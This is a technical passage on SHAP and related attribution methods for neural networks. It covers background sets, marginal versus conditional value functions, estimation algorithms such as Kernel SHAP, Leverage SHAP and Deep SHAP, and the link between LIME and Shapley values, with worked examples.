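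- The single-reference value function always takes them from one fixed input r, so v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest).
- The marginal value function takes them from a random row of the data, whatever the values of the features in S. In practice, SHAP averages over the rows of a background set.
- The conditional value function takes them only from inputs that have the same values for the features in S, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

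Suppose a model predicts the price of a house from its area and age, and we leave out the age of a house with an area of 100 square metres. A single reference might fill in an age of 20 years. The marginal version averages the model's predictions over the ages of all houses, while the conditional version averages them over the ages of only the houses with an area of 100 square metres.

A single reference is a background set with one row. For a larger set, the SHAP values are the averages of the values computed with each row as the reference. The table shows this for the two-feature network from the first section, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), at the input (3, 1).

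| Reference | Output at the reference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (4, 0) | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Background set of both rows | 1.5 (average) | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Single reference at their average, (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The score of x₁ is positive when the reference value is 0 and negative when it is 4, because a value of 3 gives a higher output than 0 does and a lower output than 4 does. Averaging the two rows into a single reference is quicker than using both, but it gives different scores because the network isn't linear. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives the same scores as SHAP throughout this table, so its users face the same choice of reference.

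A user can also choose the background set to answer a particular question. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, test a version that uses only rows for which the model gives certain outputs. If the background set contains only accepted loan applicants, for example, the scores for a rejected applicant describe what separates her from them. In their tests, this version concentrated the scores on few features, but small changes in the input changed the scores a lot.

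Because of the background set, two features that the model treats identically can get different scores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave an example in which a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). If x₁ is 2 in 90% of the data and x₂ is 2 in only 10%, their averages are 1.9 and 1.1, so their scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it reasonable because the more unusual value accounts for more of the difference between the output and its average.

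### Two features that are always equal

Marginal and conditional value functions agree if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note. Janzing and colleagues show how they can differ otherwise with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Features present | Single reference (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
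|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP values** | **1 and 0** | **0.5 and 0** | **0.25 and 0.25** |

The difference comes from the row where only x₂ is present. The marginal version still replaces x₁ with 0 or 1 at random, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional version uses only inputs where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of them, so the average output is 1. In the conditional version, adding x₂ raises the output by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second. Its score is the average of the two, 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂.

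Janzing and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the dummy property, which gives zero to a feature with no effect, because the property applies to the value function and not to the model. The conditional value function does depend on x₂.

Now consider other models that give the same output as x₁ for every input in the data. All of them have the same conditional SHAP values at (1, 1), but their marginal values differ:

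| Model | Marginal SHAP values | Conditional SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Lin and colleagues prove a general result: with conditional values, two models get the same attributions if they agree on all realistic inputs, which is a strong form of implementation invariance. With a single reference or marginal values, they show, the same attributions are guaranteed only if the models agree on every possible input. A user therefore cannot learn from conditional values which of two equal features the model relies on, while marginal values depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur.

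### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, but because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal one, assuming that features are independent. In the example above, the definition gives 0.25 and 0.25, but the approximation gives 0.5 and 0. Researchers then disagreed about whether the definition or the approximation was the mistake.

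Aas, Jullum and Løland saw the approximation as the problem, and in 2019 they developed better estimates of conditional values. One of their methods weights each training row by how close it is to the input on the present features. It then sets those features to the input's values in every row and takes the weighted average of the model's outputs. The weight has the same shape as LIME's kernel, so the user again has to choose a width. Frye and co-authors also argued for accounting for how features depend on each other in the data, and in 2020 proposed training a second model to predict the original model's output from part of the input.

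Janzing and colleagues take the opposite side. Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it, which Judea Pearl made central to the study of causality. Someone who observes that x₂ is 1 learns that x₁ is also 1. Someone who sets the model's second input to 1 changes nothing about the first. An attribution should describe what the inputs do to the output, so, they argue, it should use the effect of setting them:

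E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, with the absent features drawn jointly from the data. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have used their approximation as the definition, and the correction by Aas and co-authors was unnecessary.

Janzing and colleagues separate a person's real education and income from the numbers entered into the model. The entered numbers cause the output but not each other, so one can be changed while the other is held fixed. This may be unrealistic for the person, since more education may raise income, but it is a good way to answer a question about the model. Because marginal values ignore effects between the real quantities, they don't show what would happen if the person got more education.

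Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, where they took a feature's correct contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. They used simulated data with 3 and 10 features, and smartphone sensor data. From the sensor data, they repeatedly picked four columns at random and predicted one from the other three. Marginal values came closer to the assumed contributions. However, the formula for these contributions is exactly the marginal SHAP value of a linear model, so the test could hardly have favoured conditional values. Its results show how far the two versions differ, but they can't be used to decide which is better.

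Covert and colleagues defend conditional values by arguing that if a model predicts the probability of an outcome from all the features, its conditional average is the correct prediction for someone who knows only some of them. In the example, a person who knows only that x₂ is 1 should predict 1, as the conditional version does. The marginal version predicts 0.5 because it ignores what x₂ implies about x₁.

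Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argued in 2020 that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose, and that a user has to choose between being true to the model and being true to the data. This seems the most reasonable position, since the two versions measure different things. A bank that wants to know whether its model uses an applicant's postcode needs marginal values, because conditional values can give credit to a postcode that the model ignores. A biologist who wants to know which genes carry information about a disease may prefer conditional values, because if two genes always vary together, which one the network uses is an accident of training.

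Lin and colleagues describe estimating conditional values as more complex and error-prone than estimating marginal ones. Even with perfect estimates, conditional values can be less stable when the input changes slightly. Suppose a model's output lies between −1 and 1 and changes by at most L for each unit that the input moves. The marginal value function then also changes by at most L per unit. For the conditional one, Lin and colleagues derive a limit of L + 2M, where M measures how quickly the likely values of the absent features change. With two normally distributed features on a standard scale, 2M is about 1.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 10 at a correlation of 0.99. The actual changes may be much smaller than these limits.

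Lin and colleagues also report that other researchers modified models so that LIME and SHAP did not reveal the models' reliance on a sensitive feature. They add that Frye and co-authors could still detect such features using conditional values.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Marginal replacement combines values from two different inputs, and the combination may never occur. In the example with two equal features, keeping x₁ = 1 and taking x₂ from a random row gives (1, 0) half of the time, although the data contains no such input.

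SHAP can often create inputs that are rare in real data, even when the features involved aren't equal. Suppose two features are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. In real data, they differ by more than 0.95 in only about 0.3% of cases. If SHAP keeps one and takes the other from a random row, they differ by that much in about half of the altered inputs.

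Categorical features can lead to inputs that are impossible, not just unusual. Tables for neural networks often store an occupation as yes-or-no columns, one for each job. If an explainer treats these columns as separate features, it can create a person with two occupations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the whole occupation as one feature. A grey patch in a photograph or a row of zeros in a medical table can be just as far from the training data.

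Training fits the network's output only to real examples. The model 11x₁ − 10x₂ is correct on every input in the data, so no ordinary test would distinguish it from x₁. At (1, 0), however, it outputs 11. Its marginal SHAP values of 5.5 and −5 describe the formula accurately, but a user who expects them to explain predictions between 0 and 1 would probably find them confusing.

If two networks output probabilities and agree on all realistic inputs, their marginal value functions can differ by at most the fraction of altered inputs that are unrealistic. This limit is 0.25 when a quarter of the altered inputs are unrealistic and 0.5 when half are. A difference of 0.5 is enough to change the order of the features completely.

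Researchers have proposed several remedies. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) still set inputs, but exclude altered inputs that a separate classifier labels as unlike the data. *RelShap* (2026) points out that the explanation may then depend on the quality of that classifier. For images, some methods blur the removed area or fill it with a generated picture instead of grey. Blurring keeps the image more natural, but Covert and colleagues note that it fails to remove large shapes such as mountains.

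Another option is to train the network on inputs with placeholders for missing features, so that it learns to treat a placeholder as "unknown". This requires control over the training. Training a separate model for each subset of features avoids unrealistic inputs, but the scores then describe those models and not the original one.

### How far the scores move

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values on five data sets about financial and medical risks. They trained an additional model to estimate each version in the same way, so that differences between the scores would come from the value functions, not the software. The marginal version ranked features much like a version that draws each absent column separately. A reference of zeros matched neither, and conditional values gave different rankings again. These results suggest that zeros are not a safe substitute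 for a background set, but the models were logistic regressions and boosted decision trees, so the results may differ for neural networks.

The scores can also change when the value function stays the same and only the sample of rows changes. Hwang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same trained network and input, each time with a new background set of 100 random rows. They chose 100 because SHAP tutorials commonly use it. The results below are for FT-Transformer, a transformer network for tabular data.

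| Data set | Predictions explained | Pairs of runs with different top features | Predictions whose top feature changed in any of the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The scores changed little. But if several features have nearly equal scores, a small change is enough to reorder them, which probably explains the high figures for Give Me Some Credit. Even on German Credit, the rankings could differ greatly between runs. For one rejected applicant, the most important features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

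The researchers say some of this variation may come from Kernel SHAP sampling different masks in each run, rather than from the background set. This matters for German Credit, which has 16 features and 65,536 possible masks, because each run used only 1,024 of them. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so 1,024 masks cover every subset, and the background rows are the likely cause of the disagreement there.

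A larger background set reduces the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of the three most important features differed in 49% of the pairs with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, the disagreement disappeared when the background set contained all 313 training rows. For a large table, however, using the full training set often takes too much computation.

Other recent studies differ on how much the choice of background set matters. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) changed the background set ten times for one example from each of four time-series data sets and found Kernel SHAP the most sensitive of the six methods tested. However, four examples are very few, and the comparison served to promote a new method. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) found very similar importances and rankings with background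 sets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows. That study used a Gaussian process, a different kind of model, and averaged importance over the whole data set, so changes in the scores of single predictions could cancel out.

Some users summarise the training data with K-means instead of sampling random rows. K-means groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that using these centres greatly reduced the variation between runs. But it also changes the value function, because the centres are a different background set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the three most important features differed from those found with the full training data in 89% of comparisons using K-means centres, compared with 6% using 100 random rows.

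## How SHAP values are computed for neural networks

Exact SHAP values for M features require the model's output under all 2^M masks. At a millisecond per run, the 1,024 masks for 10 features take about a second, and the roughly 1.07 billion masks for 30 features take more than 12 days. A background set of 100 rows makes both times a hundred times longer. For decision trees, Tree SHAP computes the exact values quickly by using the structure of the trees. Most neural networks have no comparably fast exact method, so users have to estimate the values.

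More runs bring an estimate closer to the exact values for the chosen value function. They cannot correct an unsuitable reference or background set.

### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator averages each feature's changes to the output over a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. Each order gives one sample of every feature's score. All orders share the network runs at the reference and at the full input, so with M features, each order adds only M − 1 runs. The scores satisfy completeness even after a single order.

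Sarpong and Commey note that this estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled. In the two-feature network, x₁ scores 2 in one order and 1 in the other, so the estimate's standard deviation is 0.5 with one random order and 0.05 with 100.

According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), early versions drew a different sample of subsets for each feature, so the runs for one score did not help estimate the others.

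Following each random order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. Every other feature then comes before feature i in exactly one of the two orders. If features interact only in pairs, as in the two-feature network, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values.

### Kernel SHAP

When an estimator samples orders, each run helps to determine at most two scores: that of the feature that has just arrived and that of the next one. Kernel SHAP uses every run for all the scores at once, by fitting a linear model over masks as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee looked for the settings that would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. Their solution has no penalty for complexity, and it gives a mask with s features on the weight

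π(s) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose s) × s × (M − s) ]

where (M choose s) is the number of masks with s features on. For four features, the weights are:

| Features on | Number of masks | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

LIME gives masks steadily less weight as more features are turned off. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric and highest for masks with almost all features on or almost all off. These masks are informative because they show what a feature does alone and what it does when all the others are present.

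For the empty and the full mask, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the linear model must match the network exactly. This gives two constraints:

- φ₀ is the output for the empty mask.
- The scores add up to the prediction minus φ₀.

In the two-feature network, φ₀ is therefore 0 and the scores add up to 1. The two remaining masks have equal weights. The network outputs 2 when only x₁ is present and 0 when only x₂ is present. Kernel SHAP minimises (2 − φ₁)² + (0 − φ₂)² with φ₂ = 1 − φ₁, which gives the Shapley values φ₁ = 1.5 and φ₂ = −0.5.

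To see why this works for any number of features, let v(S) be the output with the features in S present, and let Δ be the prediction minus the output for the empty mask. The solution of the regression is

φᵢ = Δ/M + Σ v(S) / [ s × (M choose s) ] − Σ v(S) / [ (M − s) × (M choose s) ]

The first sum covers the subsets that contain feature i, and the second covers those that do not. Both leave out the empty and the full subset. There are (M choose s) × s/M subsets of size s that contain i, so the first sum is 1/M times the average output of these subsets, added up over all sizes. The second sum works the same way for the subsets without i. Together with Δ/M, the two sums give the Shapley value of i, which is the average output with i minus the average output without it, calculated at each of the M positions that i can have in an order and then averaged over the positions.

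The solution is simple because the weights treat every pair of features alike. Musco and Witter show that when the scores have a fixed sum, the matrix inverted in the regression acts like the identity matrix divided by M.

While preparing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that economists had published a similar result in 1988. Van Batenburg considers Lundberg and Lee's proof incomplete and gives a full one.

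Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that a regression with equal weights for all masks and no constraints returns Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. If a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to 0.75 rather than 1.

When there are many features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of masks, drawn with probabilities proportional to their weights. Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and with Shapley sampling, an older method that samples separately for each feature. They explained one input for each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every number of model runs.

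Kernel SHAP was more accurate than Shapley sampling for the same number of runs. LIME's scores could differ considerably from the SHAP values, and more runs would not remove the difference because LIME converges to different numbers. However, the test covered only one feature in each tree. Kernel SHAP also used a form of Lasso, which assumes that few features matter, so it suits the second tree.

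### Why masks work better in pairs

Many programs sample each mask together with its opposite, in which every feature that was on is off and the reverse. Musco and Witter found that pairing cut the squared error of their own regression method by a factor of about four or more in every setting of one experiment. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why it helps. They split the output for each mask into an odd part, which is half the difference between the outputs for the mask and its opposite, and an even part, which is half their sum:

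| Features present | Output | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the odd part, x₁ adds 1.5 and x₂ subtracts 0.5 in either order. In the even part, each feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and subtracts 0.5 if it comes second, so both have a Shapley value of zero in this part. The even part of any model contributes nothing to its Shapley values, but it can add noise to a regression on a random sample of masks. When the masks are sampled in pairs, the regression fits the two parts separately, and the even part no longer affects the scores.

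Pairing also means that 1,000 runs cover only 500 independent masks. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore point out that pairing is not guaranteed to help, although it did better than sampling without pairs on all their data sets.

### Accuracy for a given number of runs

Kernel SHAP is slightly biased when it samples only some of the masks, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Musco and Witter report that Covert and Lee proposed an unbiased version in 2021 and calculated its variance for large samples, but found it less accurate than the original. One possible reason is that, for a purely additive model, the original regression recovers the scores exactly from a small number of suitable masks, while the unbiased version still has sampling noise.

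Musco and Witter's own method, Leverage SHAP, samples all mask sizes equally often, whereas Kernel SHAP, with 100 features, samples masks with one feature on about 25 times as often as masks with 50 on. Leverage SHAP samples each mask in proportion to its leverage score, a standard measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression. For a mask of size s, this score is 1/(M choose s).

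Musco and Witter prove that the number of runs needed for a given quality of fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The error in the scores also depends on how far the model is from additive, so strong interactions weaken the guarantee. They tested the methods on boosted trees, for which Tree SHAP gives the exact values. The table shows the median squared error with 10 runs per feature, as a share of the sum of the squared true scores.

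| Data set | Features | Basic Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP in the shap package | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (simulated) | 60 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| NHANES (health) | 79 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Communities (crime) | 101 | 0.088 | 0.016 | 0.009 |

The shap package is much more accurate than the basic method because it samples masks in pairs and, where the number of runs allows, includes every mask of a given size. On the Communities data, even Leverage SHAP has a squared error of 0.009, so its typical error is about a tenth as large as the scores themselves.

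Newer estimators use the same runs to fit a more flexible model than a linear one. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) presents a method with three steps:

1. Fit boosted trees that predict the network's output from the mask.
2. Calculate the exact Shapley values of these trees.
3. Use sampling to estimate the Shapley values of whatever the trees got wrong, and add them.

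If the trees fit well, the third step has little to correct, so it adds little noise. Without this step, the estimate would keep any error from the trees, no matter how many runs the user used.

OddSHAP, a method by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses the trees only to find which interactions matter. It then fits a regression with those interactions, leaving out any in the even part. Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight models, with about 100 runs per feature. Two of the models were neural networks. DistilBERT, a small language model, judged film review excerpts of 14 tokens, and a vision transformer classified photographs divided into 16 patches. The table gives the mean squared errors in units of 0.00001. Errors are comparable only within a column because the columns have different scales.

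| Estimator | DistilBERT | Vision transformer | Trees on NHANES data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased Kernel SHAP | 75 | 12 | 4,700 |
| Sampling orders | 62 | 12 | 350 |
| Boosted trees without correction | 36 | 4.6 | 70 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 62 |
| Regression-adjusted sampling | 3.1 | 1.0 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight models, but regression-adjusted sampling was more accurate on both neural networks. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the six tree models.

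Another estimator in the comparison assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. It had the smallest error on a tree model for cancer data, but on DistilBERT its error was about 20 times that of Leverage SHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions among many features are mostly negligible in the trees but remain active in deep networks. An estimator that works well on trees may therefore do badly on a network.

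Another way to reduce the number of runs is to choose each mask based on earlier results. *ShaplEIG* (2026) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and picks the mask that should reveal most about the Shapley values. Refitting this model after every run adds time, which *ShapleyOG* (2026) reduces by a factor of up to 1,000 by modelling only the odd part. *ShapleyOG* reports better results than the best non-adaptive methods in the same total time if each run takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough. For a fast network, it may be better to use the time for more random masks.

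### Training a network to predict the scores

All these estimators repeat their computation for each input. For thousands of inputs, a user can instead train a second network to predict the scores directly. This is called amortisation, because the computation used for training is spread over many explanations. FastSHAP trains this second network with the same kind of weighted squared error as Kernel SHAP, so it does not need precomputed Shapley values as training examples.

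In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) instead train the explainer on rough estimates of the scores. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of the noisy values it sees for similar inputs, so random errors tend to cancel but systematic errors remain. An estimator with a known bias gave poor results in their tests.

They trained an explainer for an image classifier, with each photograph divided into 196 patches. Some of the training scores came from Kernel SHAP with only 512 masks per image. The explainer's predictions were much more accurate than the scores it had learned from. Overall, it was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 masks, although its training scores used about a tenth as many masks. For comparison, the shap package uses 2,440 masks by default for 196 features.

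The researchers also compared both approaches using the same total amount of computation, including the training of the explainer. The explainer had smaller errors for collections of 250 to 10,000 images, and FastSHAP was about as accurate as the new method. Training on noisy scores worked less well for LIME and Banzhaf values, whose scale varies more between inputs.

A trained explainer with a low average error can still be wrong about an unusual image without any warning, whereas a user of Kernel SHAP can add masks and see whether the scores settle. The explainer is also trained for one classifier and one value function, so changing either may require new training. Covert and colleagues add that it is hard to predict how much computation the training scores need for a desired accuracy.

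### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP avoids most of these runs by combining DeepLIFT's backward pass with Shapley values for the network's small components. As Lundberg and Lee described it in 2017, the multiplier of a component's input is the input's Shapley value for that component divided by the difference between the input and its reference value. Deep SHAP then uses the chain rule to combine the multipliers of all the components. Lundberg and Lee also gave a fast algorithm for the exact Shapley values of a maximum of several inputs, so Deep SHAP can share the credit for max pooling among them.

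The 2017 version used the average input as its only reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) corrected this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*. Their version makes a separate pass with each row of the background set as the reference and averages the results, because the SHAP values for a background set are averages over its rows.

Chen and colleagues also compared a black reference with 1,000 random training images as references, using a network that classified small colour photographs. With the black reference, dark areas received little credit even where they seemed important. With the training images, some of these areas received high scores. The comparison shows that the choice of reference affects the scores, but not how close the scores are to exact SHAP values.

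Averaging over a background set removes only one source of error. For each row, Deep SHAP still explains the components separately and passes the results back as if the network were linear. The Rescale rule, for example, finds the exact Shapley value for the single input of a ReLU, then divides it in proportion to the terms of the weighted sum inside. This can go badly wrong when large terms of opposite sign meet. Consider

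y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 100)

at the input (600, −700), with a reference of (0, 0). Both the sum and the output fall from 100 to 0, so the multiplier is 1:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP with Rescale | 600 | −700 | −100 |
| Exact Shapley values | 300 | −400 | −100 |

Adding x₁ first raises the output by 600, but if x₂ is added first, the unit's input is already so far below zero that adding x₁ has no effect. The exact score averages the two cases, while Rescale leaves out the second. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, so checking the sum would not reveal the error. The error disappears if no ReLU in the network switches between on and off across the masks, because the network is then linear over the masks.

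Chen and colleagues tested a similar function with four inputs, drawing 100 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. A modified RevealCancel rule came much closer to the exact SHAP values than Rescale did, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. This supports the explanation above, but the test used a single ReLU, so it doesn't show how large the errors become in a deep network, where they may add up or cancel.

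In another experiment, the researchers explained a neural network whose outputs fed into a tree model. They judged each method by how quickly the combined model's accuracy recovered when they restored the features with the highest scores first. Deep SHAP did slightly better than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples, and the researchers suspect that sampling noise worsened Kernel SHAP's result. A method can do well in this test even if its scores are not close to the exact SHAP values.

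*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extends the method to chains of separate models. For example, a bank may use a credit score from another company's secret model. Suppose the score is 50 points above the reference and lowers the bank's risk estimate by 0.20. If the scoring company attributes 30 of those points to payment history and 20 to the age of the account, their shares of the 0.20 reduction are 0.12 and 0.08. Neither company has to show the other its model. Chen and colleagues report that Deep SHAP ran about ten times faster than methods that use only a model's outputs, with equally useful explanations in their tests.

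### Expected gradients

The shap package also has a gradient-based explainer, which is easy to confuse with Deep SHAP because both work through the layers and use a background set. The gradient-based explainer uses expected gradients, which Koenen and Wright describe as integrated gradients averaged over many references. It draws a random background row and a random point on the line from that row to the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the row, then averages over many draws.

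Koenen and Wright describe the result as approximate Shapley values. But Chen and colleagues point out that integrated gradients approaches a different quantity, the Aumann-Shapley value. In the quiz from the SHAP paper, where the best of three results set the profit, expected gradients with a reference of zeros gives the first man the whole $5, because his result is the highest at every point on the line from zeros to the actual results. His Shapley value is $3. More samples would not remove this difference, so anyone publishing "SHAP values" should name the algorithm as well as the background set.

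### Language models

For a classifier such as DistilBERT, the output to explain can be the score of one class. For a model that generates text, a convenient choice is the log probability it assigns to a particular answer.

This log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Shapley values are additive, so if the answer stays fixed while the prompt changes, the score of each part of the prompt for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the answer's tokens. A user can see which part of the prompt supported which part of the answer without extra model runs. Scores for ordinary probabilities don't add up this way because the probabilities multiply.

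The number of tokens is the main obstacle. The DistilBERT excerpts had only 14 tokens, so Fumagalli and colleagues could run the model on all 16,384 masks and check the estimates against exact values. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 100 runs per token would mean 100,000 runs, and nobody could calculate the exact values for comparison.

Treating whole sentences as features reduces the number of model runs. If the 1,000 tokens form 20 sentences, 100 runs per feature makes only 2,000 in total. But the score of a sentence is generally not the sum of the scores of its words. Suppose a model gives an answer only if three words are all present, so each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of the words are in one sentence and the third is in another, each sentence gets 1/2. Chen and colleagues' 2021 method for groups of genes adds up the scores of the single features, which would give the sentences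 2/3 and 1/3 instead. A user needs to decide before grouping the tokens whether they want each sentence to count as one player or its score to reflect how many of the required words it contains.

Another way to reduce computation is to assume that a few interactions account for most of the output. ProxySPEX, which Butler and co-authors developed for large language models in 2025, fits boosted trees to a sample of masks and extracts the strongest interactions from them. OddSHAP uses ProxySPEX to find these interactions. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, the uncorrected boosted trees in their comparison are equivalent to ProxySPEX with all its interactions kept. On DistilBERT, the uncorrected trees had almost five times the error of Leverage SHAP, while both methods that added a further regression or correction did better than Leverage SHAP. The trees seem useful for finding structure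 in a language model's output, but Shapley values computed from the trees alone are not a reliable substitute for the model's, even on a text of 14 tokens.

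## When the three methods give the same numbers and when they cannot

The table repeats the earlier scores for the two-feature network at the input (3, 1), where the output is 1, and adds scores for the input (4, 1), where the output is 2. The reference is (0, 0) throughout.

| Method | Scores at (3, 1) | Scores at (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 and −1 | 4 and −1 |
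| LIME, kernel width 0.6 | 1.20 and −0.80 | 2.20 and −0.80 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale, original network | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.67 and −0.67 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale, second network | 2 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel, either network | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| SHAP | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.67 and −0.67 |

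Five rows agree at (3, 1), but some of this agreement is coincidental. For an input (a, 1) with a ≥ 2, SHAP gives x₂ a score of −0.5, because x₂ lowers the output by 1 if it is added second and has no effect if it is added first. Integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of −(a − 2)/(a − 1), which equals −0.5 only when a is 3 and approaches −1 as a grows. SHAP and LIME with equal weights, by contrast, match for every model with two features.

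### From LIME to the Shapley value

Suppose that LIME uses every mask, has no penalty, and takes the number of features that are off as the squared distance. Each missing feature then multiplies a mask's weight by q = exp(−1/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. With M features, dividing all the weights by (1 + q)^M makes them add up to 1. They are now the probabilities of the masks when each feature is on, independently of the others, with probability

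p = 1/(1 + q) = 1/(1 + exp(−1/2ν²))

(With the original kernel, exp(−D²/σ²), the exponent is −1/σ² instead.)

Because the features are on or off independently, the regression can treat each one separately. The coefficient of feature i is the average output with i on minus the average output with i off. Pairing the masks that differ only in feature i turns this into an average of the feature's effects:

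φᵢ(p) = Σ p^|S| (1 − p)^(M − 1 − |S|) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S of the other features. LIME's score is therefore the average effect of adding the feature when each of the others is present with probability p. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, proved this for games and called this average a weighted Banzhaf value.

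In the two-feature network at (3, 1), x₁ adds 1 when x₂ is present and 2 when it is absent, so its score is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The score of x₂ is −p. A kernel width of 0.6 gives p = 0.80, so the scores are 1.20 and −0.80. As the kernel gets narrower, p approaches 1 and each score becomes the effect of removing that feature alone. A very wide kernel gives p = ½, and the scores are then the ordinary Banzhaf values.

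The Shapley value is the average of these scores over all values of p from 0 to 1:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ φᵢ(p) dp

Marichal and Mathonet derive this from an extension of games that Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. One can see it by giving each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If feature i arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p, so the average effect of feature i is φᵢ(p). Random arrival times put the features in a random order, so averaging φᵢ(p) over p gives the average effect over random orders, which is the Shapley value. In the example, the average of 2 − p is 1.5 and the average of −p is −0.5.

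With two features, φᵢ(p) is linear in p, so its average over p from 0 to 1 equals its value at p = ½. LIME with equal weights therefore always matches SHAP for two features. The same holds for any number of features if they interact only in pairs.

Kernel SHAP's weights have a similar origin. In LIME, a mask with s features switched on has weight p^s (1 − p)^(M − s). Dividing this by p(1 − p) and integrating over p from 0 to 1 gives a result proportional to 1/[(M choose s) × s × (M − s)], the weight that Lundberg and Lee found. This weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, as Kernel SHAP requires.

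Covert and colleagues list other choices of weights that turn LIME's regression, without a penalty, into a known method:

| Masks that count | What LIME's scores become | Two-feature network |
|---|---|---|
| Those with at most one feature off | Effect of leaving each feature out | 1 and −1 |
| Those with at most one feature on | Effect of each feature alone | 2 and 0 |
| All, equally | Banzhaf values | 1.5 and −0.5 |
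| All, with Kernel SHAP's weights | Shapley values | 1.5 and −0.5 |

LIME's own kernel cannot produce the second row. It never gives a mask more weight for having more features absent, so p is always between ½ and 1. SHAP also uses values of p below ½, where most features are absent.

### Three features that act together

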